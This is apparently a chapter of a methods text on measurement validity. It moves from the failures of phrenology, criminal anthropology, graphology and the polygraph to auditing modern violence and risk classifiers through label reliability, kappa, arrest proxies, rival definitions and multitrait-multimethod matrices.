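Franz Joseph Gall, a German physician, offered the mechanism that Lavater's system lacked. In the 1790s he proposed that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that a large organ pushes the skull outwards into a bump. *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* (Bauerle, 2026) describes how Gall located the "tendency to murder" above the ears after noticing a bump there on the skulls of carnivorous animals, a student who enjoyed torturing animals, a public executioner and a butcher. The list doesn't include a murderer, and to test the link Gall also needed to know how many gentle people had the same bump.

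Public demonstrations won people over to phrenology. *An Account of Dr. Gall's System of Craniology* describes a prison visit that both supporters and opponents of the theory attended. The steward and chaplain had listed the most notorious inmates and their characters, and the visitors checked each of Gall's readings against the list, which he had not seen. He immediately found a strong sense for mechanics in a locksmith imprisoned for counterfeiting coins, who was already known for that talent. Withholding the list was a sensible precaution, but the staff had brought Gall only inmates they considered remarkable, so nobody learned how often he would have found the same talents and vices in an ordinary crowd.

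A Paris demonstration in 1839 had a different weakness. According to *Account of a Phrenological Visit to the Penitentiary for Young Criminals*, a phrenologist named Voisin felt the heads of several hundred boys in front of a committee from the Royal Academy of Medicine. He picked out 254 whose good or bad qualities seemed most distinct and sorted them into four classes, with 61 in the worst and 25 in the best. The prison's governor, who was present, then gave evidence on these boys' characters. A stricter test would have had him write down his opinions first and would have included the boys Voisin found hard to place.

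Animal experiments did the most to discredit phrenology. By 1822 the French physiologist Pierre Flourens had linked the cerebellum, where Gall placed the sexual drive, to the coordination of movement. He found no evidence that mental traits had separate locations in the cortex. Other investigators failed to replicate phrenological findings, and by the 1840s scientists had mostly abandoned phrenology.

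Phrenology's defenders could easily explain away contrary evidence because Gall had never fixed the boundaries of his organs. His pupil Spurzheim raised their number from 27 to 35 and later dropped the unpleasant ones. In *Phrenology* (1860), Clift conceded that nobody could place every organ "to the hundredth of an inch" and quoted a leading phrenologist's view that others remained undiscovered. A bump that didn't match a person's character could therefore be attributed to an undiscovered organ. An earlier review, also called *Phrenology*, quotes the argument that such an admirable system could hardly have grown out of scattered observations unless it was founded in nature. That argument is weak when the people who built the system also chose the observations.

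In *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (2018), Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi tested Gall's claims using brain scans of 5,724 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They first used the scans to measure the curvature of each person's scalp at 40,962 points. They then looked for places where curvature varied with the participants' questionnaire answers and test results. At the usual 5% threshold, about 2,000 points would look significant by chance alone, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and no significant effects remained.

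This result is weaker than the sample size suggests. Parker Jones and colleagues chose their proxies partly as a joke, using beef-eating for the murder instinct and the number of vehicles in a household for larceny. They also dropped 12 of their 23 faculties from the results, mainly because too few participants had jobs such as poet or mathematician. A phrenologist could reasonably object that eating beef doesn't measure a murder instinct. Their second test, which compared the shape of the scalp with the folding of the brain beneath it, is harder to dismiss. They found almost no relation between the two. If bumps on the head don't reflect the brain, phrenology's proposed mechanism fails, and a better measure of the murder instinct would not fix that.

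### Lombroso's born criminal and Goring's convicts

The Italian physician Cesare Lombroso held that many criminals were a distinct type of person, throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution who could be recognised from their skulls, faces and bodies. His *Criminal Man* (1876) opened with skull measurements, which *Biology and Criminology* reproduces. Lombroso classed 39 of 65 criminal skulls as abnormally small.

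That majority depends on where he drew the line. He counted skulls 520 millimetres around as normal and skulls of 510 millimetres as abnormal. Of the 39 abnormal skulls, 19 measured exactly 510, so moving the line by one centimetre would have cut the group to 20. The count is also of little use without the same measurements from law-abiding people of similar height and background.

The theory appealed to readers partly because it came with instruments, photographs and measurements to the millimetre, but British doctors noticed problems with the samples. Clouston, in *Modern Medico Psychology and Psychiatry* (1895), remarked of Lombroso's school that "the greater the villain the better was the specimen". *The Criminal Type*, an article from the same year, pointed out that conclusions about female prisoners often rested on no more than twenty cases.

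Charles Goring, an English prison doctor, tested whether criminals are a distinct physical type. His book *The English Convict* (1913) used data on 96 traits in more than 3,000 prisoners, which he and other prison doctors had collected and the statistician Karl Pearson's laboratory had helped to analyse. Goring compared types of offender with one another, and prisoners with groups such as undergraduates, soldiers and hospital patients. He found no features that separated convicts from everyone else, and concluded that no physical criminal type exists. He remarked that an undergraduate's head measurements predicted whether he was studying in England or Scotland better than whether he would become a professor or a convict.

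The one physical difference was that convicts were shorter and lighter than other men. Goring also thought they were less intelligent, and called defective intelligence the one vital mental factor in crime. The Mataura Ensign's *Head of the Convict* (1913) quotes him as tracing most criminality to "natural stupidity" rather than wickedness. The evidence for this was much weaker than the evidence against Lombroso. Goring relied on impressions of prisoners' intelligence, formed by people who knew the men were convicts, instead of using the tests that had recently become available. A psychologist who reviewed the book added that duller criminals are less able to conceal guilt and smaller ones less able to escape arrest. If so, some of the differences between convicts and other men reflect which criminals get caught.

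After showing how to refute one biological theory of crime, Goring accepted another on data that could not settle it. He concluded that people inherit a tendency to crime at about the same rate as physical traits, and that their parents' example hardly matters. He argued that fathers hide sexual offences from their sons more than they hide theft, yet sons resembled their fathers about as closely in one as in the other. But a father who hides his offences still raises his son in the same poverty, watched by the same police, so the resemblance doesn't have to come from heredity.

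The American anthropologist Earnest Hooton tried to defend the physical theory in 1939 by comparing nearly 14,000 prisoners with about 3,200 other people. He reported that criminals were physically inferior. Critics replied that his law-abiding groups, which included firemen from Nashville and militiamen from Massachusetts, differed from each other as much as they differed from the prisoners. A comparison group helps only if it resembles the main group in everything except the trait being studied.

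### Handwriting analysis and Forer's experiment

Graphologists claim that handwriting reveals personality. They might read rising lines as optimism and large letters as self-confidence. Employers, notably in France and Israel, used such readings to choose staff. The rules seem plausible because the words used to describe the handwriting already suggest the trait. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, showed people handwriting samples paired at random with personality descriptions. The participants still reported seeing the kinds of links that graphologists describe.

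Clients' impressions that their own reports are accurate are also almost worthless as evidence. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality questionnaire and, a week later, gave each a typed sketch with the student's name on it. The students rated how well it described them from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. Forer then revealed that the sketches were identical. He had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book, including one saying that the reader is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved.

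Nearly everybody is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, so the students were right to agree with that description. But they mistakenly treated its truth as evidence that the questionnaire could tell them apart. Forer could have tested that by giving each student several different sketches without names and asking which was theirs. With five sketches, a student who guessed would be right one time in five.

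Flattery also helps. *Benefits of Practical Phrenology* (1835), a satirical report from the American West, describes two travelling phrenologists who sold written character readings for a dollar each. When one gave a customer an unwelcome reading, the other was ready to examine the customer again and revise it.

Tests of graphology had to separate the handwriting from the content of the text, because job applicants often submit a short handwritten account of their lives, and anyone can learn something from reading it. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (1986), in *Can Graphology Predict Occupational Success?*, asked graphologists to rate bank employees from texts of this kind. Their ratings agreed somewhat with the supervisors' ratings, but a clinical psychologist with no training in graphology did about as well, and so did a simple formula based on biographical facts in the texts. In a second study,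 five graphologists tried to match each of 40 successful people to one of eight professions and did no better than chance.

Neter and Ben-Shakhar (1989) combined 17 studies in *The Predictive Validity of Graphological Inferences*. Graphologists had modest success with texts that contained biographical content, but psychologists without graphological training did at least as well. When the texts were neutral, the graphologists' accuracy fell to about zero.

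Graphologists object that copying a set text makes people write unnaturally. That could explain a fall in accuracy on copied passages, but not why untrained readers do as well as graphologists on spontaneous ones. If letter shapes carried extra information, the graphologists should have done better. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake about a violence classifier that gives high scores to users who mention a conviction for assault. The company might conclude that the model detects subtle signs of intent, when a search for the word "convicted" would have found the same users.

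### The polygraph

Unlike a phrenologist, a polygraph examiner measures something that changes when people lie. The polygraph records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while the examiner asks questions. It became popular with American police in the 1920s and 1930s, and suspects sometimes confessed when told they had failed.

In the most common polygraph format, the examiner compares reactions to two kinds of question. A woman suspected of stealing from the till might hear "Did you take the money?" and "Have you ever taken anything that wasn't yours?" In theory, a thief will react more strongly to the first question, and an innocent woman to the second, because she is probably unsure of her answer or ashamed of it. But an innocent woman may realise that only the first question can get her fired. If her heart races when she hears it, the examiner will conclude that she is lying.

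The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It found that the bodily responses they measure, such as sweating, are not specific to lying, since fear of a false accusation and other kinds of stress can also produce them. It also found that researchers had done little to develop or test a theory connecting deception to the measurements. Better sensors can't solve this construct problem, because they would only measure the same responses more precisely.

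The council found that the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth much better than chance when the test concerns a specific incident and the people taking it have not learned how to defeat it. It selected 57 studies, mostly laboratory experiments in which volunteers committed mock crimes and then denied them, and the typical AUC was about 0.86. The council was much more critical of using the polygraph to screen employees for spies, who are rare.

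Polygraph accuracy in the laboratory may not carry over to real suspects, because a volunteer in a mock theft has little to fear from a false accusation. Many field studies use confessions to establish who was guilty. Examiners press people who fail the test, and some of them confess, which confirms the result. If a guilty person passes, nobody presses for a confession and the case may never enter the study. The council also said that members of stigmatised groups might react more strongly under examination even when they tell the truth, and noted that there was little research on this.

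Polygraph examiners often answer such criticism by saying that the test produces confessions and that the prospect of taking it deters some people from lying. Both effects can be real, but neither shows that the recordings detect lies, because a suspect who believes in the machine might confess even if it were unplugged.

The concealed information test uses the same sensors to measure whether a suspect recognizes a detail that only the culprit and the police know. If the killer used a rope, the suspect hears a list such as "knife, rope, pistol, hammer, poison". An innocent person has no reason to react most strongly to the rope and will do so about one time in five. With six independent questions, the chance of an innocent person reacting most strongly to the right item every time is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. Because the test measures recognition, examiners don't need a theory of lying to interpret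 it. However, investigators must have enough details that the newspapers haven't printed.

### Warning signs in a modern classifier

Several of the old mistakes are easy to repeat with a user-risk classifier. A company that collects stories of flagged users who were later arrested repeats Gall's method unless it also finds out how many flagged users were harmless and how many unflagged users were arrested. Reviewers who are shown a score of 0.93 before they read the conversation are like the prison governor in Paris, because they know the answer before they give their own. When a flagged user does nothing harmful for a year, the company can say that its warning must have worked. It may be right, but if it says so every time, it is using Socrates' defence of Zopyrus, and no harmless user can ever count as a mistake by the classifier.

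Scores that follow social standing or ethnicity can be harder to recognise as a fault, because people who already believe in the hierarchy will see them as confirmation. Bauerle writes that the American physician Charles Caldwell claimed in the 1830s that enlarged "animal organs" at the back of Africans' skulls made them unfit for freedom. Yet when the Fowler brothers, leading American phrenologists, examined the Black abolitionist William Cooper Nell, they reported that he had integrity and an excellent memory. Abolitionists used such findings to argue against slavery. Both sides could use phrenology because its rules hardly limited what a practitioner could find.

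Since rates of violence can also differ between groups, it is more informative to check whether the score still predicts violence among people of the same background. If Goring's convicts were short mainly because they had grown up poor, height should only weakly predict crime among men who grew up equally poor. If a violence score separates rich neighbourhoods from poor ones but can't separate violent from peaceful people within either, it probably measures wealth.

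### Whether machine learning revives these practices

Stark and Hutson argue that much current AI is a new form of physiognomy. They define "physiognomic AI" as software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer or rank their character, capabilities, protected status or future social outcomes. They compare its methods and claims with those of phrenology. Phrenologists invented descriptive categories and then treated them as real parts of the mind, and developers do something similar when they treat a label such as "criminal" as a natural property of a person. Both fields appeal to the common belief that faces reveal character, and both advertise their usefulness. The phrenologist Nelson Sizer wrote in 1882 that people had once asked whether phrenology was true but now asked whether it benefited mankind.

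Stark and Hutson want lawmakers to ban the whole category. Their definition is probably too wide for a ban, because it includes "behavioural characteristics", which could cover a borrower's missed payments or a man's record of assaulting his wife. They also say these systems predict no better than random number generators, which is an overstatement.

Andrews and colleagues accept that the systems they criticise, mostly face classifiers, can reach high accuracy on held-out data, and that real patterns in the data explain this. They dispute how researchers interpret those patterns. Developers often advertise their methods as free of human bias, much as Galton and Pearson hoped to collect facts without any theory to distort them. But a correlation does not include its own explanation, so any explanation in the conclusion must come from the researcher, and it goes untested if the researcher never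 states it. Andrews and colleagues add that developers seldom read the history of the field they are entering, and that training a publishable model can take only a few hours.

They also argue that acting on a prediction means accepting a causal explanation of it. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score treats the applicant as the source of the risk, even if the score reflects the bank's own past discrimination. This seems right when the action is a judgement on the person, but less so when a score only decides the order in which cases are reviewed.

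One objection is that a bad history doesn't make every later correlation false. Stark and Hutson attack Wang and Kosinski's 2018 study of faces and sexual orientation. Wang and Kosinski agree that people are right to reject physiognomy, but say its reputation made the subject taboo and led people to presume that faces and character are unrelated. Parker Jones and colleagues likewise think scientists should test unfashionable ideas instead of dismissing them. They point out that good childhood nutrition might increase both skull growth and intelligence scores, producing a correlation that phrenologists could have mistaken for proof.

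Critics of phrenology rejected too much. Gall was right that different parts of the brain do different things, but Flourens's authority kept that idea out of favour for almost forty years. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who had lost his speech after damage to one region of the brain. That region was far from the place below the eye where later phrenologists had put language.

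The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the word "phrenology" as a refutation, but it doesn't help a developer whose only evidence is accuracy. Goring's convicts were shorter and lighter than other men, so a model trained on his measurements would have identified held-out convicts better than chance, and a prison could have advertised it as a detector of criminality. This history is a reason to ask for more evidence before accepting such a name, especially when nobody can explain why the sign and the trait should go together. There is more initial reason to trust a classifier that responds to a written plan to attack a named person than one that responds to punctuation, because the plan has an understandable connection to the attack.

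## Evidence from the labels: who assigned them and whether they agree

Once a company has defined its target, someone must label the examples used to train the model. Before looking at the model, an auditor can learn a lot from who assigned these labels, what those people could see, and how often they agreed when working separately.

### How developers choose a label

*Measurement as Bricolage* reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had decided what their models should predict. They mostly started from the data they had, hence "bricolage", which means making do with whatever is at hand. They weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and how easily a model could move to another school or hospital.

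Participants often compromised on validity. One wanted to predict "health complications" in diabetes and began with heart disease. This proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to kidney markers already among the model's inputs. The new model did better, but perhaps only because its inputs and target overlapped. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, not to treat patients. Another participant dropped any project whose AUC fell below 0.7, but nobody described a similar cutoff for validity.

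Some of the improvised labels were clever. One participant defined a student's "work ethic" as the gap between the student's actual grades and the grades that test scores would predict. When the participant later taught a class, students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework. This gives the label some support, but a student might also fall short of predicted grades because of illness or a night job. Another participant abandoned a model for coeliac disease because doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the model would have to screen everyone.

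The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, so the interviews can't show how common such compromises are. But they do suggest asking any developer which other labels were tried and why they were dropped. If a developer chose a label because it was easy to predict, high accuracy is weak evidence that the label was a good choice.

### Cohen's kappa

When people assign the labels, an auditor can have two of them mark the same cases independently. For example, two of the chatbot company's reviewers could each read the same 100 conversations and mark each one "likely" or "not likely" to lead to violence.

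| | B: likely | B: not likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: likely** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **A: not likely** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 84 conversations, which sounds good. But two people who each marked 20 conversations at random would agree on about 68 of them: 4 that both marked "likely" (0.2 × 0.2) and 64 that both marked "not likely" (0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

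κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the property is rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 20 of 1,000 conversations as "likely" and never pick the same one. They still agree on 960 conversations, or 96%, but kappa is about −0.02. A company that reported only the 96% would hide that its reviewers never agreed on a single dangerous user. Kappa also depends on how common the property is and how hard the cases are, so kappas from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

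### The ceiling that unreliable labels impose

Unreliable labels limit how well any score can match them. Each label contains a part that other raters would reproduce and a part that is peculiar to one rater on one day. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variation that belongs to the reproducible part, and the correlation between two raters' marks estimates it. (When both raters mark the same share of cases, as in the table, this correlation equals kappa.) A model's scores have a reliability too, for instance the correlation between the scores that two training runs give the same conversations. If the errors are independent, the highest correlation that the scores can have with the labels is

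*r*ₘₐₓ = √(reliability of labels × reliability of scores).

With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the ceiling is √0.36, or 0.6, even if the stable part of the score is exactly what the raters have in common. Averaging five such raters would increase their reliability to 0.77, by the formula given earlier for children's honesty, and raise the ceiling to 0.83.

Marks from two of these raters correlate at only 0.4, so a model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with a rater's marks predicts them better than another rater does. It does this by learning the raters' common opinion and averaging out their quirks, which a panel of raters could also do. A company might advertise this as better than human judgement, but the model is not necessarily any better at recognising violent people.

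A correlation of 0.8 with a single rater's marks would be a warning sign, because it is above the ceiling. It would mean that the model's errors are correlated with the rater's, perhaps because near-copies of the same conversation are in both the training and the test data, or because a language model drafted the labels that the raters were supposed to assign.

High agreement can also be misleading, because the formula counts everything the raters share as signal. If every contractor finds a certain dialect threatening, that shared reaction raises kappa, the reliability and the ceiling. Adding more contractors who react the same way makes the labels more reliable but no more accurate. An auditor can look for such a stereotype by recruiting raters from different backgrounds or by checking the labels against an outcome that no rater supplied.

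### Perceived trustworthiness in place of trustworthiness

People agree to some extent about which faces look trustworthy, so a model can learn to predict their opinion. Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, used such a model to study the history of trust. They trained it on computer-generated faces that other researchers had designed to look more or less trustworthy. The model took in measurements of facial muscles, such as those used in smiling, and estimated how trustworthy a face would look.

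On avatars held out from training, the model's estimates correlated 0.85 with the intended levels. On photographs of 768 real faces, they correlated only 0.22 with people's ratings, accounting for about 5% of the variation in those ratings. Safra and colleagues expected a low figure because the avatars had no hair or skin texture. They also checked that the model shared people's bias toward rating women, younger people and smiling faces as more trustworthy. This check is sensible for a model of first impressions, but the same bias would be a reason to reject the model as a measure of anyone's honesty.

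They then applied the model to 1,962 English portraits from 1505 to 2016 and 4,106 portraits from across Western Europe. The estimates rose over time in both collections. The original title and abstract described this as an increase in "trustworthiness" and linked it to the decline of violence and the rise of democratic values.

Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, objected that this confused how a face looks with how the person behaves, since people may smile because they are uncomfortable or to deceive. They also pointed out that the avatars were all white, that the raters were mostly from rich Western countries, and that few people in the past could afford a portrait. The article they criticized contained no statistical test of the link with violence, and the link with democracy disappeared once the analysis allowed for the passage of time.

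The *Author Correction* (2022) by Safra, Chevallier and colleagues changed "trustworthiness" to "perceived trustworthiness" throughout the article, including in the title, and removed the claims about violence and democratic values from the abstract. It states that the algorithm does not measure anyone's actual trustworthiness, but the corrected article still calls the results suggestive of "an actual shift in social trust".

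That claim could be true even if the people in the portraits were dishonest. In *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* (2023), Guillou, Safra and Baumard argue that people in more trusting societies take more trouble to look trustworthy. The rise in estimated trustworthiness could also have come from more middle-class people having their portraits painted in later centuries, so they tried the method on 966 portraits of European sovereigns and found a rise there too. They found none in 2,291 portraits from the palace of Versailles, so the historical claim is still open. The model's estimates would not help a bank predict which applicants will repay, because the model was trained on data that didn't record anyone's behavior.

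### Arrest in place of offending

The label for the COMPAS risk score is a new arrest within two years, so it records an event rather than an opinion. According to the *FAQ Document* from Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, the general scale counts arrests for minor offences as well as serious ones.

The best-known dispute about COMPAS mostly took this kind of label for granted. Both sides counted people as having reoffended if the authorities brought a new case against them. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with the new charges they faced over the next two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high-risk; among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants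 and 47.7% of white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe replied that similar proportions of each group reoffended among the people rated high-risk. Both sides were right, because when the groups' base rates differ, a score that is equal in Northpointe's sense generally can't also have equal error rates.

The share of offences that lead to an arrest varies widely by type of crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent crimes with one victim and one offender that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Averaged across states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. The true rates are probably lower, since these figures leave out unreported crimes.

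Arrest rates also vary by location, even within one state. In Memphis, 26% of reported simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Suppose a man in each city has a 50% chance of committing an assault that someone reports. The Memphis man then has a 13% chance of being arrested, and the Nashville man has a 27% chance. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the Nashville man as about twice as risky, although both men are equally likely to commit a reported assault.

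For the violent crimes that Fogliato and colleagues studied, police arrested 56% of white offenders and 42% of Black offenders, contrary to what critics of arrest records usually expect. Much of the gap arose because arrest rates were low in cities such as Memphis and Detroit, where many of the Black offenders were. The researchers accept the ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. But a developer who adjusted labels on the assumption that arrest records always overstate Black offending could make some labels less accurate.

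If a court only needs to rank defendants in one county, differences between cities don't matter, but differences between offences still do. Someone likely to commit rape could get a lower score than someone equally likely to commit aggravated assault, because police make arrests for rape less than half as often.

Findings can also change with the outcome a researcher picks. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), Black defendants whom COMPAS rated low-risk were rearrested at rates up to 6.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same rating, but the two groups' rates of return to custody did not differ.

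*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) tested whether COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts things it isn't meant to measure. Its AUC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The test did not establish that the score captures anything beyond youth. The result for race narrowly missed the threshold, and Coston treats a failure as inconclusive. A score could also pass the test and still predict arrests instead of crimes.

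### Labels for intent

Intent often has no official record, not even an imperfect one. People with different purposes can write the same message, so a label for intent usually records a reader's guess. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions avoided guessing when it built a model to find welfare fraud. Coston recounts that the department labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. This label didn't distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes.

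Three datasets from 2026 obtain intent labels in other ways. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) presents MALINT, 1,600 news articles that annotators labelled with help from professional fact-checkers. The annotators first decided whether an article was credible or disinformation, then marked the disinformation articles for five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. Two annotators working separately agreed on credibility for 85.31% of articles and on intent for 65.19%. If both used the two main credibility labels in their final proportions, 85.31% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68. Agreement between supervisors later passed 95%, but only after discussion, so the earlier figures are better evidence of how far independent readers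 agree.

Credible articles in MALINT are free of malicious intent by definition. An accurate story planted to wreck an alliance would therefore be labelled free of malicious intent, while a false article about vaccines could be labelled malicious even if its writer sincerely believed it. Modzelewski and colleagues define malicious intent as a generalisation of narratives that recur in disinformation, so a classifier can learn to recognise those narratives. Many of them have a distinctive vocabulary. For anti-scientific views, a model that only counted words reached an F1 score of 0.595, against 0.122 for random guessing and 0.738 for the best language model. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one score with a maximum of 1. The models had only the article itself as evidence of what its author wanted.

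*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem that chatbot companies face. Its annotators read prompts that users might send to a language model, wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, and marked each prompt as safe or harmful. The dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. On prompts that more than one person annotated, agreement about harm was moderate (kappa = 0.55), though the researchers had deliberately picked prompts that were difficult for an earlier classifier. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts, so a model trained on the original labels would have learned to classify harm noticeably differently.

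Ferrao and colleagues also compared the sentences about intent by converting each one to a vector and measuring how closely the vectors aligned, with 1 as a perfect match. Pairs of human descriptions averaged 0.62, while descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, averaged 0.50 against the human ones. This suggests that descriptions from such a model are a poor substitute for human ones on hard prompts, but the size of the gap is hard to judge without a figure for unrelated sentences.

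Classifiers that learned from the human descriptions performed best on average across five outside safety benchmarks, so the descriptions are useful. But a classifier learns from them how careful readers interpret a prompt, because the annotators saw only the prompt and could not ask its sender anything.

Some developers avoid disagreement over labels by choosing each label before the conversation is written. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft benchmark built this way. A fixed procedure chose each sample's label, such as "malicious" or "abusive". Malicious samples have an explicit attack objective, such as getting round a security control. Abusive samples contain deliberate attempts to use an AI agent for something outside its purpose without attacking its security. GPT-5.4 then wrote a conversation to fit the label. A second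 language model checked the result, and the researchers discarded samples that didn't fit instead of relabelling them. They also reviewed a random subset of the accepted samples by hand.

The plan called for 1,000 conversations, 250 in each of four classes, and 887 passed the checks. These included 237 benign conversations but only 185 malicious ones. Because the checks required each conversation to show enough evidence for its label, they would tend to remove malicious requests that looked innocent, which are the examples a company needs if it is trying to catch careful attackers.

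The labels have one advantage, which is that each fictional user's purpose is known with certainty. They suit the benchmark's main task of testing whether a detector can tell when a request doesn't fit the agent it was sent to. But a classifier trained on such data to judge real people would learn how one language model portrays malice, and checks by another language model can't show whether real attackers write that way. In a separate experiment on more than 10,000 recorded agent runs, Copty and colleagues used a stronger kind of label, based on what had happened in the agent's environment.

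### Relabelling under rival definitions

Even raters who agree perfectly may be following only one of several defensible definitions. An auditor can test how much the choice of definition matters by writing down each one, labelling the same conversations under each, training a model on each set of labels and comparing which people the models flag.

Suppose the chatbot company has a million users and sets every model to flag 1,000 of them. One definition requires a stated plan to injure an identifiable person, and another requires only an expressed wish to hurt somebody. If the two lists share 300 users out of 1,700 different people, the overlap is about 18%. The auditor also needs to know how much the lists vary by chance. If two training runs under the same definition share 850 users, their overlap is 74%. Most of the difference between the lists from the two definitions then comes from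 the choice of definition, so whether the company labels hundreds of users dangerous depends on which definition its policy staff wrote.

A small overlap doesn't make either definition wrong. If the company cares about both plans and wishes, it needs two scores with accurate names. It has no basis for labeling both lists "dangerous users".

*Construct Validity* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture on research methods for economists, proposes a more formal version of this test. AI has made it easy to produce many measures of the same concept, for example by changing the instructions to a language model. The researcher starts with a fixed list of candidate measures and states in advance what any good measure should do, in the spirit of Cronbach and Meehl's network. A measure might have to correlate at least *c* with a related quantity, correlate at most *d* in absolute value with an unrelated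 one, and differ by at least δ standard deviations between two groups known to differ. The candidates that meet every requirement form the admissible set. The researcher then calculates the quantity of interest under each admissible measure and reports the full range of results.

For example, a company might want to know what share of its flagged users are under 25. It starts with four definitions for flagging users and rules out one because its scores correlate 0.35 with swearing, above the company's preset limit of 0.2. The other three give shares of 22%, 31% and 58%. The company should report a range of 22% to 58%, or a wider one that allows for sampling error in these shares and in the correlations used to rule out definitions.

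Dell and Rambachan warn that when measures are easy to produce, it is also easier to search for a convenient answer. If the company disliked the 58%, it could lower the limit on swearing until that definition failed. They recommend basing the limits on earlier evidence and publishing by how much each candidate definition passes or fails each requirement, so that readers can see which results depend on a definition that barely passed.

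If the same language model applies all the rival definitions, the labels may also overlap only because it marks the same alarming conversations each time, whatever its instructions. Dell and Rambachan advise including some well-accepted measures that come from a different method. The company could have different people relabel a few hundred conversations by hand under each definition, then check whether the labels still overlap.

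## Correlational evidence: comparing a score with other measures of the same and different traits

Long before language models, psychologists learned from questionnaires and ratings that measures can agree merely because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. For example, a score on an honesty questionnaire reflects both honesty and how readily people agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. Nobody can separate the two by measuring one trait with one method, so Campbell and Fiske measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

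### A worked matrix for the violence classifier

Suppose the chatbot company recruits volunteers and has a language model score their conversations separately for risk of violence and emotional distress. Clinicians who haven't seen the scores then interview the same people and rate both traits. In the invented results below, the reliabilities in brackets come from repeated training runs for the model and from pairs of clinicians for the interviews.

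| | Model: violence | Model: distress | Interview: violence | Interview: distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: violence** | (0.84) | | | |
| **Model: distress** | 0.75 | (0.84) | | |
| **Interview: violence** | 0.30 | 0.12 | (0.71) | |
| **Interview: distress** | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 | (0.71) |

The model's violence score correlates 0.30 with the clinicians' violence ratings. Noise can't explain why this is so low, because the reliability ceiling is about 0.77. The score contains some information about violence, since it correlates more with those ratings than with the clinicians' distress ratings (0.12). Campbell and Fiske require at least that much. They also want two measures of one trait to agree better than measures of two traits made by the same method. The score fails this second test badly, because it correlates 0.75 with the model's own distress score and only 0.30 with the clinicians'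 violence ratings.

The clinicians' two ratings correlate at only 0.35. If the link arose because violent people really are distressed, as a developer might argue, the clinicians should have found one nearly as strong.

With a few assumptions, the company can estimate how much of the violence score comes from the method. Suppose that a share *t* of the score's variation comes from the trait, a share *m* comes from whatever the model responds to in both tasks, and the rest is independent noise. Suppose also that the shares are the same for distress, and that the model and the clinicians have no bias in common. Correlations across methods then come only from the traits, so the true correlation between violence risk and distress is 0.12 / 0.30, or 0.4. That leaves two equations:

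- *t* + *m* = 0.84, because the reliable part of the score consists of trait and method.
- 0.4*t* + *m* = 0.75, because the two model scores share the method and the overlap between the traits.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6*t* = 0.09, so *t* is 0.15 and *m* is 0.69. About 15% of the variation in the violence score reflects violence risk, 69% reflects the method and 16% is noise. The matrix doesn't show what the method part consists of. The model might give high scores on both traits to anyone who writes long, emotional messages, or its internal representations of the two traits might overlap.

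### What real matrices look like

Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected were about this bad. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy and for honesty correlated .74, but their honesty ratings correlated only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. The children seem to have rated mainly how much they liked each other, which psychologists call a halo effect.

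Some traits do pass. Campbell and Fiske also examined ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists who had lived in small teams for six days. The trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .46 with their teammates' ratings of it, which was higher than nearly all the correlations between different traits in the same comparison. However, self-rated assertiveness correlated .48 with teammates' ratings of how talkative the person was, so even assertiveness was hard to tell apart from talkativeness, the trait closest to it.

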